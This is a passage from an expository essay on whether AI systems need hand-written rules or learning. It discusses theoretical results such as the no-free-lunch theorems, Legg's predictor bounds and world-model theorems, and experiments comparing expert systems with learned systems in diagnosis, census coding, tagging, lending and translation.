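| Rules written | Share of cases covered |
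|---|---|
| 10 | 24% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 100% |

Every tenfold increase in rules adds 19 percentage points of coverage, so doubling the rules from 1,000 to 2,000 raises coverage only from 62% to 68%. To get from 81% to 100%, the builders must write 90,000 more rules, nine times as many as they already have, and on average they will need each new rule about once in 470,000 cases.

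Waltz's solution was to store a large database of past cases with the right answers, instead of writing rules for particular cases, and to treat each new case like the most similar old ones. He had tried this on US census forms. He expected neural networks to miss the strangest cases too, so he was arguing for keeping all the data, not for learning in general.

Rare cases are a problem for data as well as for rules. In the example above, the rarest kind makes up one case in 1.2 million, so a random sample of a million cases has only about a 56% chance of containing it. Collecting data still takes less work than writing rules if the data accumulates through ordinary work, as hospital records do. Much of this advantage disappears if people have to label every example specially.

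The calculation also depends on each kind of case needing its own rule, which is often false. Almost every sum of two ten-digit numbers is one nobody has seen before, but one short procedure handles them all. Written rules can cope with rare cases when those cases share something people can describe. When they share nothing, a learning system can't generalise to them either and can only memorise the ones it has seen. Learning has its clearest advantage when rare cases resemble common ones in ways nobody can state exactly, as is largely true of tacit knowledge.

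Many builders also don't need to cover every rare case. A program that handles 81% of insurance claims and passes the rest to staff may be well worth having, but one that drives a car can't hand every unusual situation to a person with a second's notice.

### Cheap rules

Turing, Papert and Waltz all considered how long people would take to write rules, but a language model can now write a rule in seconds. At one rule an hour and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need fifty years to write the 100,000 rules in the example above. Many copies of a model could draft them in a day.

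This removes most of the labour that Turing calculated, but much less of the bottleneck that Feigenbaum described. If a tax lawyer explains a regulation and a model turns the explanation into code, the lawyer has a very good version of McCarthy's advice taker. But the method still depends on the expert's explanation, so it doesn't help a surgeon who cannot say how an operation should feel.

Somebody also has to check the rules. A set of 100,000 rules contains about five billion pairs, and any pair might conflict. It may take a long time to find out whether the rarest rules work, because the cases they cover hardly ever come up. Models can write both rules and tests, which helps when there is a clear standard of correctness, as with a sorting program. It helps less with a rule for spotting sarcasm, because a person or a trained system still has to judge the examples.

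A model can also write rules from its own knowledge, without an expert. These rules may be as readable as a person's, but they are not hand-written, because the knowledge in them came from the model's training. Scott remarked in 1983 that if students did not form their own concepts from practice, it would be just as easy to program a machine to write programs as to teach a beginners' programming course. Machines do now write programs, and they learned to by training on enormous amounts of human-written code.

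## What mathematical results show

A proof can cover every possible program, including ones nobody has written, but only for the exact problem the mathematician defines. One of the simplest useful problems is a game with two levers.

### Two levers

One lever always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. A programmer who doesn't know which one pays has to write a program that pulls the levers 100 times. Suppose the program ignores its results. If it pulls the left lever 70 times and the right lever 30 times, it earns 70 if the left lever pays and 30 if the right one does, an average of 50. Any other split also averages 50, and so does pulling at random.

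A program that follows the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss" earns 100 if its first pull wins and 99 if that pull loses, so it averages 99.5. No program can average more, because the first pull has to be a guess.

A program that remembers which lever to pull next is learning, even if it remembers nothing else. So learning is necessary in principle for a single program that must do well both in the world where the left lever pays and in the world where the right one does. A builder might write in the correct lever by luck, but can't do so on purpose, because nobody knows which lever pays until the program is running. If the builder did know beforehand that it was the left one, the rule "always pull left" would earn 100 without any learning.

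But the learning procedure is also a hand-written rule, eight words long, so people who think hand-written rules suffice and people who think learning is necessary could both cite this program as evidence.

The rule works because the same lever keeps paying. Suppose instead that the paying lever changes after every pull. After a win, the program stays with a lever that has stopped paying, and after a loss, it switches to the lever that paid a moment ago. It can therefore win only on its first pull, so it earns 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. A program that always pulls left would earn 50. It is not a coincidence that the learning program's two averages, 99.5 and 0.5, themselves average 50.

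### No free lunch

If every possible pattern of paying levers over the 100 pulls were equally likely, earlier pulls would not help predict the next one. Every program would then average exactly 50, whether or not it learned. Computer scientists call such results "no free lunch" theorems.

The best-known version of the no-free-lunch theorem is about sorting things into two classes. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) recounts that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved it in the 1990s. They showed that every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on examples it has not seen, across all possible yes-or-no problems. A junk-mail filter that looks at only two features of a message shows why.

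| Mentions a prize | Sender in address book | Junk? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | ? |

A learner that has seen the first three kinds of message has to guess whether the fourth is junk. The rule "junk if it mentions a prize" fits all three examples and classifies the fourth as junk. The rule "junk if it mentions a prize and the sender is a stranger" fits them equally well but classifies the fourth as not junk. If both rules are equally likely to be right, any guess is right half the time.

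More examples still do not determine the labels of unseen inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows that with *n* possible inputs and *k* possible answers, there are *k*^*n* ways to label all the inputs, and *k*^(*n*−*m*) of them still fit after *m* different examples. With 20 yes-or-no features, for instance, there are 1,048,576 kinds of message. A junk filter that has seen labelled examples of a million kinds still has 2^48,576 ways to label the rest, and for each remaining kind, exactly half of these label it "junk".

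Most people will still have an opinion about the fourth row because they know something about mail. That knowledge acts as an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without inductive bias cannot generalise. As the table shows, it can only repeat the labels it has seen.

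Inductive bias can take many forms. Quinlan's ID3 tends to produce short decision trees, so it favours rules that a short tree can express. The knowledge that engineers build into the design of image-recognition networks is also an inductive bias. Animals inherit much of their inductive bias.

According to *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994), any such preference that helps a learner do better than guessing in some situations must make it do worse than guessing in others, as happens to the lever program when the levers alternate.

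These theorems show that data alone is never enough, but they don't favour hand-written rules, because they apply to those too. A rule such as "junk if it mentions a prize", written without any knowledge of mail, also averages 50% accuracy over all possible worlds. The theorems establish that generalising requires some built-in assumption in principle, but not how much has to be built in or whether a person has to write it.

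### Whether the world is a mixture of all possible worlds

*For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* accepts that Schaffer's law is true, but objects that it adds up performance over all problems without considering how probable each one is, so it matters only in "a uniformly random universe". *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) says more bluntly that no real machine-learning problem is like this, because real cases resemble one another in ways that connect the ones a learner has seen to the ones it hasn't.

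Goldblum and colleagues tried to measure how far the real world is from a random one using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Almost all random data is incompressible. The chance that a random string of binary digits has a program even 20 digits shorter than itself is below one in 500,000. But Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in collections of images and tables of records, which would have been practically impossible if the labels had been random.

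Goldblum and colleagues also tested networks designed for vision on data of a different kind. They took tables of data about things like airline delays and clicks on adverts, rearranged them as images and gave them to the networks. They could still mathematically guarantee most of the accuracy that the networks achieved on new cases. They concluded that one flexible learner with a preference for simple answers can work in many fields, so people do not have to design a special learner for each. If that is right, the part that people must build in can be small and general, and Turing's child machine looks more reasonable than it does from the no-free-lunch theorems alone.

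It is harder to say why the preference for simplicity works. The natural explanation, that the world is simple, risks being circular. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that this doesn't help explain the success itself. Simplicity also depends on the language we use to describe things.

The same work offers another explanation, that people make data simple when they decide what to measure and how to classify it. This seems plausible to me for a lot of machine learning. In junk-mail filtering, for example, people invented the category "junk" and chose to record the sender and wording of each message. If so, learned systems depend on human knowledge that nobody wrote down as a rule.

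Wolpert proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that reasoning alone cannot justify the step from fitting past data to predicting new data, so anyone who uses such a method is assuming something about the physical universe. The assumption is fairly safe when new cases come from the same source as the old ones, but much less safe when conditions change. For example, if the left lever wins on each of its first hundred pulls, the results fit "left always pays" and "left pays for the first hundred pulls" equally well.

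### How long a good predictor has to be

Legg (2006) proved, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, that no short program can learn every pattern that a computer could generate.

Legg considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A program "learns to predict" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It may use unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that generates it, and Legg defined the complexity of a predictor in the same way.

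The proof pairs any predictor with a second program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess. The predictor gets every digit of that program's output wrong. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, since it adds only the instructions to run the predictor and flip each guess. So every predictor fails completely on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. A predictor that can learn all sequences up to complexity *n* must therefore be at least about *n* digits long.

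Legg's theorem implies that nobody can write a short program by hand that learns to predict every sequence a much longer program could generate. The limit applies equally to short learning programs, because Legg counted the length of the whole predictor before it sees the sequence. Training doesn't avoid the limit either, because if a trained network can learn all sequences up to complexity *n*, the training program and training data must together contain about *n* digits of information.

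However, Legg also showed that a very simple program can learn to predict some sequences that are far more complex than itself. For example, suppose a random string of a million digits repeats forever. A program that ignores the sequence has to contain all million digits. A program of a few lines can instead look for repetition and continue whatever it finds, and it will get every digit right soon after the string starts again. As in the lever game, the learner has an advantage because it can get the information from the world, so nobody has to put it into the program.

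Legg also showed that only sequences that are extremely slow to compute require long predictors. One short, fixed program can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute, except perhaps for some early digits. After *n* digits, it runs every program of up to *n* digits for 2^(*n*+1) steps, keeps those whose output matches the sequence so far, and uses one of them to predict the next digit. By the hundredth digit this takes about 6 × 10^60 steps, which is too many for the program to be usable.

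Legg's theorem shows that, in principle, no short program can learn everything, but it does not rule out a simple child machine that could learn what people know. His impractical predictor suggests that a short program would take impractically long to learn even easy things by brute force. A builder can save time by putting more into the program at the start, whether by writing it or by training. Legg expected mathematics to be little help in finding good programs of this kind. He proved that above a certain level of power, which he guessed was around 1,000 digits of complexity, nobody can prove that any particular predictor is that powerful. He thought very general predictors would have to be developed mainly by experiment.

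### Learning in order to reason

Even a program that contains all the right rules may take too long to work out what follows from them. Suppose an expert system has rules about 50 yes-or-no facts, and a user asks whether some statement is true in every situation the rules allow. The simplest method is to check all 2^50 (about a million billion) combinations of facts. Much faster methods exist for many sets of rules, but the general problem is NP-hard. No known method stays fast on all large cases, and most experts think none exists.

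In the 1990s, Roni Khardon and Dan Roth considered a system that learns about its world to answer questions, instead of receiving rules. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) summarises their result. They took an NP-hard reasoning task and the task of recovering a certain kind of logical formula from random examples, which nobody knew how to do efficiently. A system that did both together could be efficient.

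The combined task can be easy even though its two parts are hard, because the system only needs enough experience to answer the questions. It doesn't need to recover the formula or deduce anything from it.

In a simplified version, a system that has observed 500 random situations must judge whether a statement always holds. It answers yes if the statement was true in all 500. If the statement is false in 1% of situations, the chance that it was true in all 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The system does 500 checks instead of a million billion, but its "always" means "nearly always", and it will miss exceptions too rare to appear in its experience, such as the rare cases that worried Waltz.

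Learning is necessary here at most in the practical sense. If a person wrote down the same 500 situations by hand, the program could answer just as quickly. Part of the advantage therefore comes from storing examples instead of rules, regardless of where the examples came from. However, recording situations is usually much easier than inventing a realistic sample of them.

Khardon and Roth deliberately avoided proving conclusions from rules. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* brings such proofs back, so that the system can also use background knowledge that a person has stated, along with rules that hold only most of the time.

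*Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) is about systems that learn rules separately and then chain them together. Its example is the question of whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. People and language models can answer this without having seen examples about Greek philosophers and kitchen appliances, presumably by combining something they know about Aristotle with something they know about coffee machines. Chaining learned rules in this way is safe as long as each rule still holds in the situations that arise along the way, but a rule learned from ordinary cases may fail in an unusual combination of them.

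### What a capable agent must contain

Newer theorems show what an agent must contain, given what it can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can be given many different goals, each with several stages. One example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to consider how likely the repair is to work and how likely it is to find an engineer.

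Richens and colleagues proved that an agent must contain an approximate world model if its chance of reaching each goal is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance. They define a world model as the probabilities of what will happen next after each action in each situation. They proved the result by showing how an observer could extract the model from the agent's choices.

Suppose a lever pays 70% of the time. The observer asks the agent to bet on whether the lever will pay more than *k* times in the next 100 pulls or at most *k* times. A perfect agent bets on "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 69 and "at most *k*" from 70 upwards. From the value of *k* where the agent switches, the observer can work out that the lever pays about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every action in every situation gives the whole model. For a perfect agent and goals with up to 101 stages, the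 theorem limits the error for this lever to about 0.065, and this limit shrinks as the goals get longer.

Real agents are not good at everything, so Richens and colleagues also tested imperfect agents, which they trained in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still extract a fairly accurate model of that world as long as the agents did well on average.

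Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals are all immediate does not need a world model. This fits Brooks's walking robot, which reacts to its sensors and cannot accept new goals. Brooks later argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit internal representations. If the theorem applies, that approach has a limit, because an agent that can pursue many long-range goals will contain a world model even if nobody intended it to.

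An earlier result is about changes in the environment instead of the goal. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must contain an approximate model of causes and effects if it makes good decisions after any of a very large set of possible changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them, and so needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision does not alter the things that matter to its success, which might include diagnosis but excludes steering a car.

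Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that the agent can only partly see. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumed only that the agent performs well on average, and proved that such an agent, if it sees only part of its world, must have a memory that works somewhat like a set of beliefs. Nayebi also noted that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test.

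Theorems by Richens and colleagues and by Richens and Everitt show that, in principle, a general agent needs knowledge of the world, but not that it must get that knowledge by learning. Richens and colleagues describe their result as showing that general agents "must have learned" a model of their environment. As they stress, however, the theorem holds however the agent was trained, because the proof depends only on the agent's choices. Somebody who already knew all the probabilities could write them into a planning program, which would satisfy the theorem without having learned anything. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse of their result, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions.

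These results matter for the practical question because they show that reactive rules cannot replace a model. For a world with 20 states and five actions, a complete model has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, which a person could type in. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe each state, there are about a million states, and the table has 5.5 trillion entries. Most actions affect only a few facts, so a programmer could write a much shorter description, but someone would still need to know all of the important effects and exceptions.

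Some worlds are also too poorly understood to describe in advance. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent in such a world will need to do some learning while it is in use, and that how quickly it can act and see the results will limit how fast it learns. Acting and seeing the result could take as little time as one pull of a lever or as long as several years of drug trials.

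## Experiments comparing written and learned rules on the same task

The most direct way to compare hand-written rules with learning is to build a system of each kind for the same task and count the mistakes, but researchers have seldom done this. Ben-David and Frank gave several reasons in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems* (2009): few organisations will pay for two systems for the same job, companies hide their good systems from competitors, and hardly anyone publishes a failure. The comparisons that exist don't all favour the same approach.

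### Soybean diseases

The computer scientists Michalski and Chilausky published one of the earliest comparisons of written and learned rules in 1980. They studied a program for diagnosing soybean diseases. The user answers questions about a sick plant, such as whether its leaves have spots and whether the weather has been wet, and the program lists the most likely diseases. Michalski, Davis and colleagues described the program for plant scientists three years later in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*.

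The program could use either of two sets of rules. The researchers wrote the first set from plant pathologists' explanations of how they recognise each disease. A learning program produced the second set to fit a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed.

The experts' rule for powdery mildew, for example, gives 80% of the score to three main signs: it is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface. The other 20% comes from two supporting signs, low rainfall and a temperature that is at least normal. A plant with all three main signs, in normal rainfall and temperature, has one of the two supporting signs, so it scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program lists the highest-scoring disease first, followed by any others that score within 0.2 of it.

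The researchers tried both sets of rules on 340 cases.

| | Experts' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| Diagnoses offered per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules failed to put the right disease first in 96 cases, compared with 8 for the learned rules. But the experts' rules nearly always listed the right disease, so their errors were mostly in ranking similar diseases. They would be much worse than the learned rules for a grower who wanted a single answer, but only slightly worse for one who planned to check two or three possibilities anyway.

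The diagnoses for the test cases also came from pathologists. So the rules that experts stated reproduced experts' diagnoses less well than the rules a program learned from such diagnoses, as we would expect from Michie's account of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

However, Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, pointed out that the learning program started with some knowledge that experts had supplied, so the experiment compared experts' rules with a mixture of expert knowledge and learning. People had also chosen the features that describe each plant, selecting ones relevant to diagnosis.

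There are doubts about the experts' rules too. Around 1990, Marion Edwards tried to reproduce some of the results with a public copy of the data, and failed even for simple rules (Bloedorn and Edwards 1992, *Soybean data explanation*). One expert rule gave low rainfall as a sign of rhizoctonia root rot, but all ten cases of that disease in her test data had high rainfall. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the experts' rule required normal or high rainfall and the learned rule normal or low, and two versions of the data gave conflicting evidence about which was right. The public copy also had mistakes, including 144 plants recorded as having normal stems but having fallen over. Edwards thought somebody had probably swapped "yes" and "no".

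These two diseases make up 20 of the 340 test cases, so errors on them could account for only about 6 percentage points of the 26-point gap. A faulty rule can also misclassify plants that have other diseases, so the effect could be a little larger, but it probably doesn't explain the result.

### Rules from introspection and rules from records

Ben-David and Mandel ran their own test, in which the learning system got no expert knowledge. Business students graded 100 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale, based on scores for four qualities, such as how well the lecturer explained important concepts and how they treated students. The students then wrote rules, preferably if-then rules, that would reproduce their own grades. For each student, the researchers trained a small neural network on 70% of the grades and used the other 30% to test both the network and the student's rules.

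The comparison used mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and real grades. A method that is always one grade out scores 1. The students' rules averaged 1.269 and the networks 0.319, and the network did better than the rules for all 14 students. The networks also took less of the students' time, since most students finished the grading in under twenty minutes but needed more than an hour to write the rules.

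The students' rules, however, did worse than a program that ignored the four qualities and always predicted the average grade. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so such a program would have scored about 0.98, compared with 1.269 for the rules. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against competent rule-writers. Ben-David and Mandel acknowledged that the students were not experienced decision-makers, that imaginary lecturers may not have motivated them, and that a real expert system goes through many revisions, while the students' first version was final. Of the sixty students who heard the explanation, only 14 completed both parts to their own satisfaction.

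In *A Comparison of Machine Learning with Human Judgment*, Kattan, Adams and Parks (1993) gave teams of people historical data from cheque processing and asked them to work out rules from it, rather than explain their own judgement. The teams could sort the data as they liked and had plenty of time. On new cases, they were as accurate as two programs that learn decision trees, one of them Quinlan's ID3, and more accurate than a neural network.

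Kattan and colleagues still advised knowledge engineers against having people write rules from records, because people take longer and do no better than a good learning program. But their result suggests that people can write good rules when they have records to study. Such rules are hand-written, and a person has also learned them from data. The students may have done badly because they had to describe their own judgement, though the tasks and the people differed in too many other ways to be sure.

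### A hand-written grammar that won

The strongest result for hand-written rules is from linguistics. Many English words belong to more than one word class. "Walk", for example, can be a noun or any of several forms of a verb, and a program called a tagger uses the context to decide which. *Comparing a Linguistic and a Stochastic Tagger* (Samuelsson and Voutilainen, 1997) compared a tagger that used about 3,600 hand-written rules with one that had learned from examples.

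The hand-written tagger starts with every possible reading of each word and deletes those that the context rules out. For example, a rule might delete the verb readings of a word straight after "the". The learned tagger got its statistics from 357,000 words of text marked with the correct word classes. It finds the most probable sequence of classes, given how often each class follows the two before it and which classes each word usually has.

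The test used 55,000 words of text that was new to both taggers. Two linguists independently marked the correct class of each word and agreed on 99.3% of them before any discussion. Nearly all of their disagreements were clerical errors.

The hand-written rules sometimes leave a word with two or more readings, which makes it easier to avoid mistakes. To make the comparison fair, Samuelsson and Voutilainen let the learned tagger keep extra readings too, and compared error rates at equal levels of remaining ambiguity.

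| Average readings left per word | Learned tagger's errors | Hand-written tagger's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.026 | 3.72% | 0.43% |
| 1.070 | 2.80% | 0.10% |

In the first row, the learned tagger made about 2,050 mistakes in 55,000 words and the hand-written one made about 240. The learned tagger's error rate was between 8.6 and 28 times higher than the hand-written tagger's.

More training text of the same kind would probably not have allowed the learned tagger to match the hand-written one. Samuelsson and Voutilainen trained it on larger and larger samples, and its error rate had stopped falling by 322,000 words. The tagger used only the classes of the two previous words, so no amount of training text would have let it use clues from far away in the sentence, as some of the hand-written rules could. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this learner than against learning in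 general. Part of the gap also came from vocabulary, since the hand-written tagger had a large dictionary. When the learned tagger had to choose one reading per word, it got 4.7% of words wrong, and words absent from its training text accounted for 2.0 of those percentage points.

In a sense, the hand-written tagger had also learned from data. Its builders tested new rules on the learned tagger's training text, and whenever a rule deleted a reading that the text marked as correct, they corrected either the rule or the text. Both systems therefore relied on the same 357,000 marked words, and the hand-written rules were more like those of the cheque-processing teams than those of the students.

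Voutilainen was the main author of the hand-written tagger, so he had a stake in the result, but the blind marking and fresh test text make bias an unlikely explanation. The study did not compare the labour involved. Samuelsson and Voutilainen acknowledged that the rules took considerable effort, and that learning might well take less effort to produce a tagger that is right 95–97% of the time.

### Data, labour and computing power

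The US census is the best case for studying that trade-off, because its researchers recorded the labour and varied the amount of data. In the 1990 census, about 22 million people described their jobs in their own words, and each answer needed one of 232 industry codes and one of 504 occupation codes. Assigning the codes entirely by hand would have cost around $15 million.

The Census Bureau had spent eight years on an expert system for assigning codes to people's answers. The system compared the answers with phrases from the clerks' coding manuals, and specialists who knew the manuals worked closely with the programmers. *Trading MIPS and Memory* (Creecy and Masand, 1992) described a rival system that stored 132,247 answers with their correct codes and gave each new answer the code of the most similar stored answers. Waltz recommended this method for coping with rare cases.

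The matching system used the stored answers to calculate how much weight to give each word. The general machinery code was right in 24% of cases where the industry answer contained "shop" and 29% of cases where the occupation answer contained "machinist", but in 93% of cases where both words appeared. The word "attorneys" indicated the legal services industry in 98% of cases, compared with only 68% for "attorney". A specialist writing rules would be unlikely to guess that the plural matters so much.

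Each system coded the answers that met a confidence threshold and left the rest to clerks. The researchers set the thresholds so that the systems' error rates were no higher than those of human coders, who got about 10% of industry codes and 14% of occupation codes wrong.

| | Matching to past cases | Expert system |
|---|---|---|
| Industry codes handled | 63% | 57% |
| Occupation codes handled | 57% | 37% |
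| Effort to build | 4 person-months | 192 person-months |

Waltz's report of the previous year put the matching system's figures at 67% and 53%, which average out to the same 60%.

The 4 person-months leave out the cost of the stored cases, each of which clerks had coded three times and experts had reviewed. At $15 million for 22 million answers, one coding costs about 68 cents, so the triple coding comes to roughly $270,000 before the experts' time. That would offset the 188 person-months saved only if a month of the builders' time cost less than about $1,400, so the matching system was probably still cheaper, though by much less than 4 person-months against 192 suggests. Creecy and Masand argued that the cases shouldn't count against their system because the Census Bureau had collected them to test the expert system. But testing takes far fewer cases than learning does, and they considered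 5,000 enough for their own tests.

The matching system's lead also depended on how many cases it had. When the researchers kept only a tenth of the cases, accuracy on industry codes fell by 12 percentage points, and each doubling of the cases added 3 or 4 points. They found that a change in accuracy led to a similar change in the share of answers the system could handle. So with a quarter of the data, it would have handled about 56% of industry codes, roughly the same as the expert system. Its lead on occupation codes was much bigger, and if those codes followed the same pattern, it would have stayed ahead even with a tenth of the data. These are rough estimates, because the researchers varied the amount of data only for a simplified version of the industry task.

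Computing power also mattered. In 1990 Creecy and two colleagues had built a different learning system from the same cases on an ordinary computer, and it did worse than the expert system. The matching system ran on a Connection Machine, a supercomputer that cost about $1 million. Its manufacturer, Thinking Machines, employed both Masand and Waltz, so they had a commercial reason to favour this approach. Still, in about two years, a faster computer and a method that made use of it allowed a system learning from the same labelled cases to overtake the expert system. The expert system was harder to improve. When specialists added phrases and rules, its performance often barely changed and sometimes got worse.

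### The choice of measure

Ben-David and Frank tested an expert system that graded loan applicants for a large Israeli financial institution and had taken a couple of person-years to build. They compared the expert system with dozens of learning programs from a standard collection, all on their default settings, using 390 cases for which they knew both the expert system's grade and the correct one. They trained each program on nine-tenths of the cases and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times so that every case was used once for testing.

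The expert system's position depended heavily on how they counted mistakes.

| Measure | Expert system's rank | Learners significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of grades exactly right | 21st of 37 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 3rd of 37 | 0 |
| Average size of the error | 14th of 20 | 7 |

Cohen's kappa adjusts the share of correct grades for the share expected by chance. For example, a program that gave every applicant the most common grade would be right 29% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

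Ben-David and Frank trusted the first two measures more. They argued that loan grades form an order from worse to better, and that even the best credit officer can't tell a creditworthiness of 0.83 from one of 0.82. This is reasonable, but counting only exact matches treats a grade that is one step out as just as bad as one that is nine steps out, and a lender would surely prefer the first. On the measure that takes account of the size of the error, several learners did better than the hand-written rules.

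The lack of a significant difference on the other measures may also be due to the sample of 390 cases, which was too small to distinguish a modest advantage from chance. The best learner got 48.7% of grades exactly right and the expert system got 43.3%, a gap of 21 applicants, but the margin of error on each figure was more than 5 points.

Ben-David and Frank needed only a few days to produce dozens of learners that were about as good as an expert system that had taken several months to build. But the institution had no suitable data when it started, so writing rules was the only practical way to begin. The 390 cases accumulated while staff were testing the expert system, and that testing helped to produce the data for learners that could have replaced the rules. The experts were also more comfortable with rules they had defined themselves.

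### Expert systems and chatbots

In all of these experiments, the learner needed labelled examples of the task. A chatbot doesn't, because it has already learned from a huge amount of general text, so a hospital with no data of its own can use one straight away. Some expert systems, whose rules are written by hand, now contain several decades of work.

DXplain is a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital has been developing since the 1980s. It describes more than 2,680 diseases and has hundreds of thousands of entries linking them to symptoms and test results. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the March 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases with known diagnoses. The cases had never been published, so the chatbots are unlikely to have seen them in training.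 Each program produced a ranked list of 25 possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the right one was on it.

| Right diagnosis on the list | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without laboratory results | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| With laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 58% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the gap between 72% and 64% is three patients. The systems also received different input. The chatbots read the plain text of each case, but DXplain can't read a case description, so physicians picked out the findings and two of the researchers translated them into its vocabulary. The researchers also worked at the laboratory that makes DXplain.

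People could find the causes of DXplain's mistakes. In one case, its description of a disease lacked a relevant blood finding. In another, it counted the patient's three weeks of chest pain too heavily against a torn aorta. An editor can correct both entries. At least one of the two chatbots listed the right diagnosis in six of the nine cases that DXplain missed, so all three programs missed the diagnosis in only three of the 36 cases.

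With only 36 patients, Feldman and colleagues could not have detected a moderate difference. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) got a clearer result in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, which compared seven language models with a program called Exomiser on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. Diagnostic laboratories use Exomiser widely. It can analyse a patient's genes, but here it only compared signs and symptoms with stored descriptions of diseases. It ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, against 23.6% for the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. It ranked the right disease in the top ten in 58.5% of cases, against 36.8% for o1-preview.

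This result is some evidence against the long-tail argument, since rare diseases are the sort of cases Waltz expected rule-writers to miss. But medicine may be unusual, because specialists have spent many years describing rare diseases one by one, and few other fields have had similar work. The test also suited Exomiser. Its developers ran the study, and they gave the language models lists of standardised medical terms, the form of input Exomiser uses, instead of a doctor's notes.

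In *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap between ChatGPT-4 and Isabel Pro, a commercial program that ranks diseases by how often a patient's symptoms appear with them in a curated medical collection. On 201 cases, Isabel Pro had the right diagnosis in its top ten 65.0% of the time, compared with 68.7% for ChatGPT-4. Some of the cases may have been in ChatGPT-4's training data, since 165 of them came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When the researchers repeated an identical request to ChatGPT-4, the right diagnosis kept the same rank in only about 80 of the 201 cases.

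All of these chatbots are several generations old. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study that tested 21 language models throughout 2025. According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), the models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities. The study included no expert system, so it doesn't show whether DXplain or Exomiser would still lead. Feldman and colleagues scored only lists of possibilities, so their earlier results cover the part of the job at which the newer models were weaker.

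### A grammar book and its examples

With a language model, a person can give the same system either written rules or examples, both in plain language, and see which helps more. In an experiment called *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues gave models a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a newly documented language that was not in their training data, and reported that the models could then translate to and from English. This looked like a success for McCarthy's idea of a program that people improve by telling it things.

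But a grammar book contains translated example sentences as well as explanations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, gave the two separately to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored its translations of 100 test sentences, with higher scores when the characters and words more closely matched a reference translation.

| What the model received | Into Kalamang | Into English |
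|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and translated words only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word notes | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations, about 81,000 words, make up more than 80% of the book. Adding them to the best selection of examples raised the score by 0.7 points in one direction and lowered it by 0.3 in the other. Extra examples helped far more. When the model already had the whole book and a word list, another 400 translated sentences raised its score by 5.4 points into Kalamang and 6.5 into English. Aycock and colleagues also trained a much smaller translation program on only the book's example sentences, and it scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book when translating into Kalamang. In Nepali and Guarani, for which they also had grammar books, the examples did better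 than the full book by up to 4 points.

The model did much better with the explanations than with nothing. But when translating into Kalamang, it scored 29.1 with a plain list of words and their translations, compared with 22.6 with the explanations alone.

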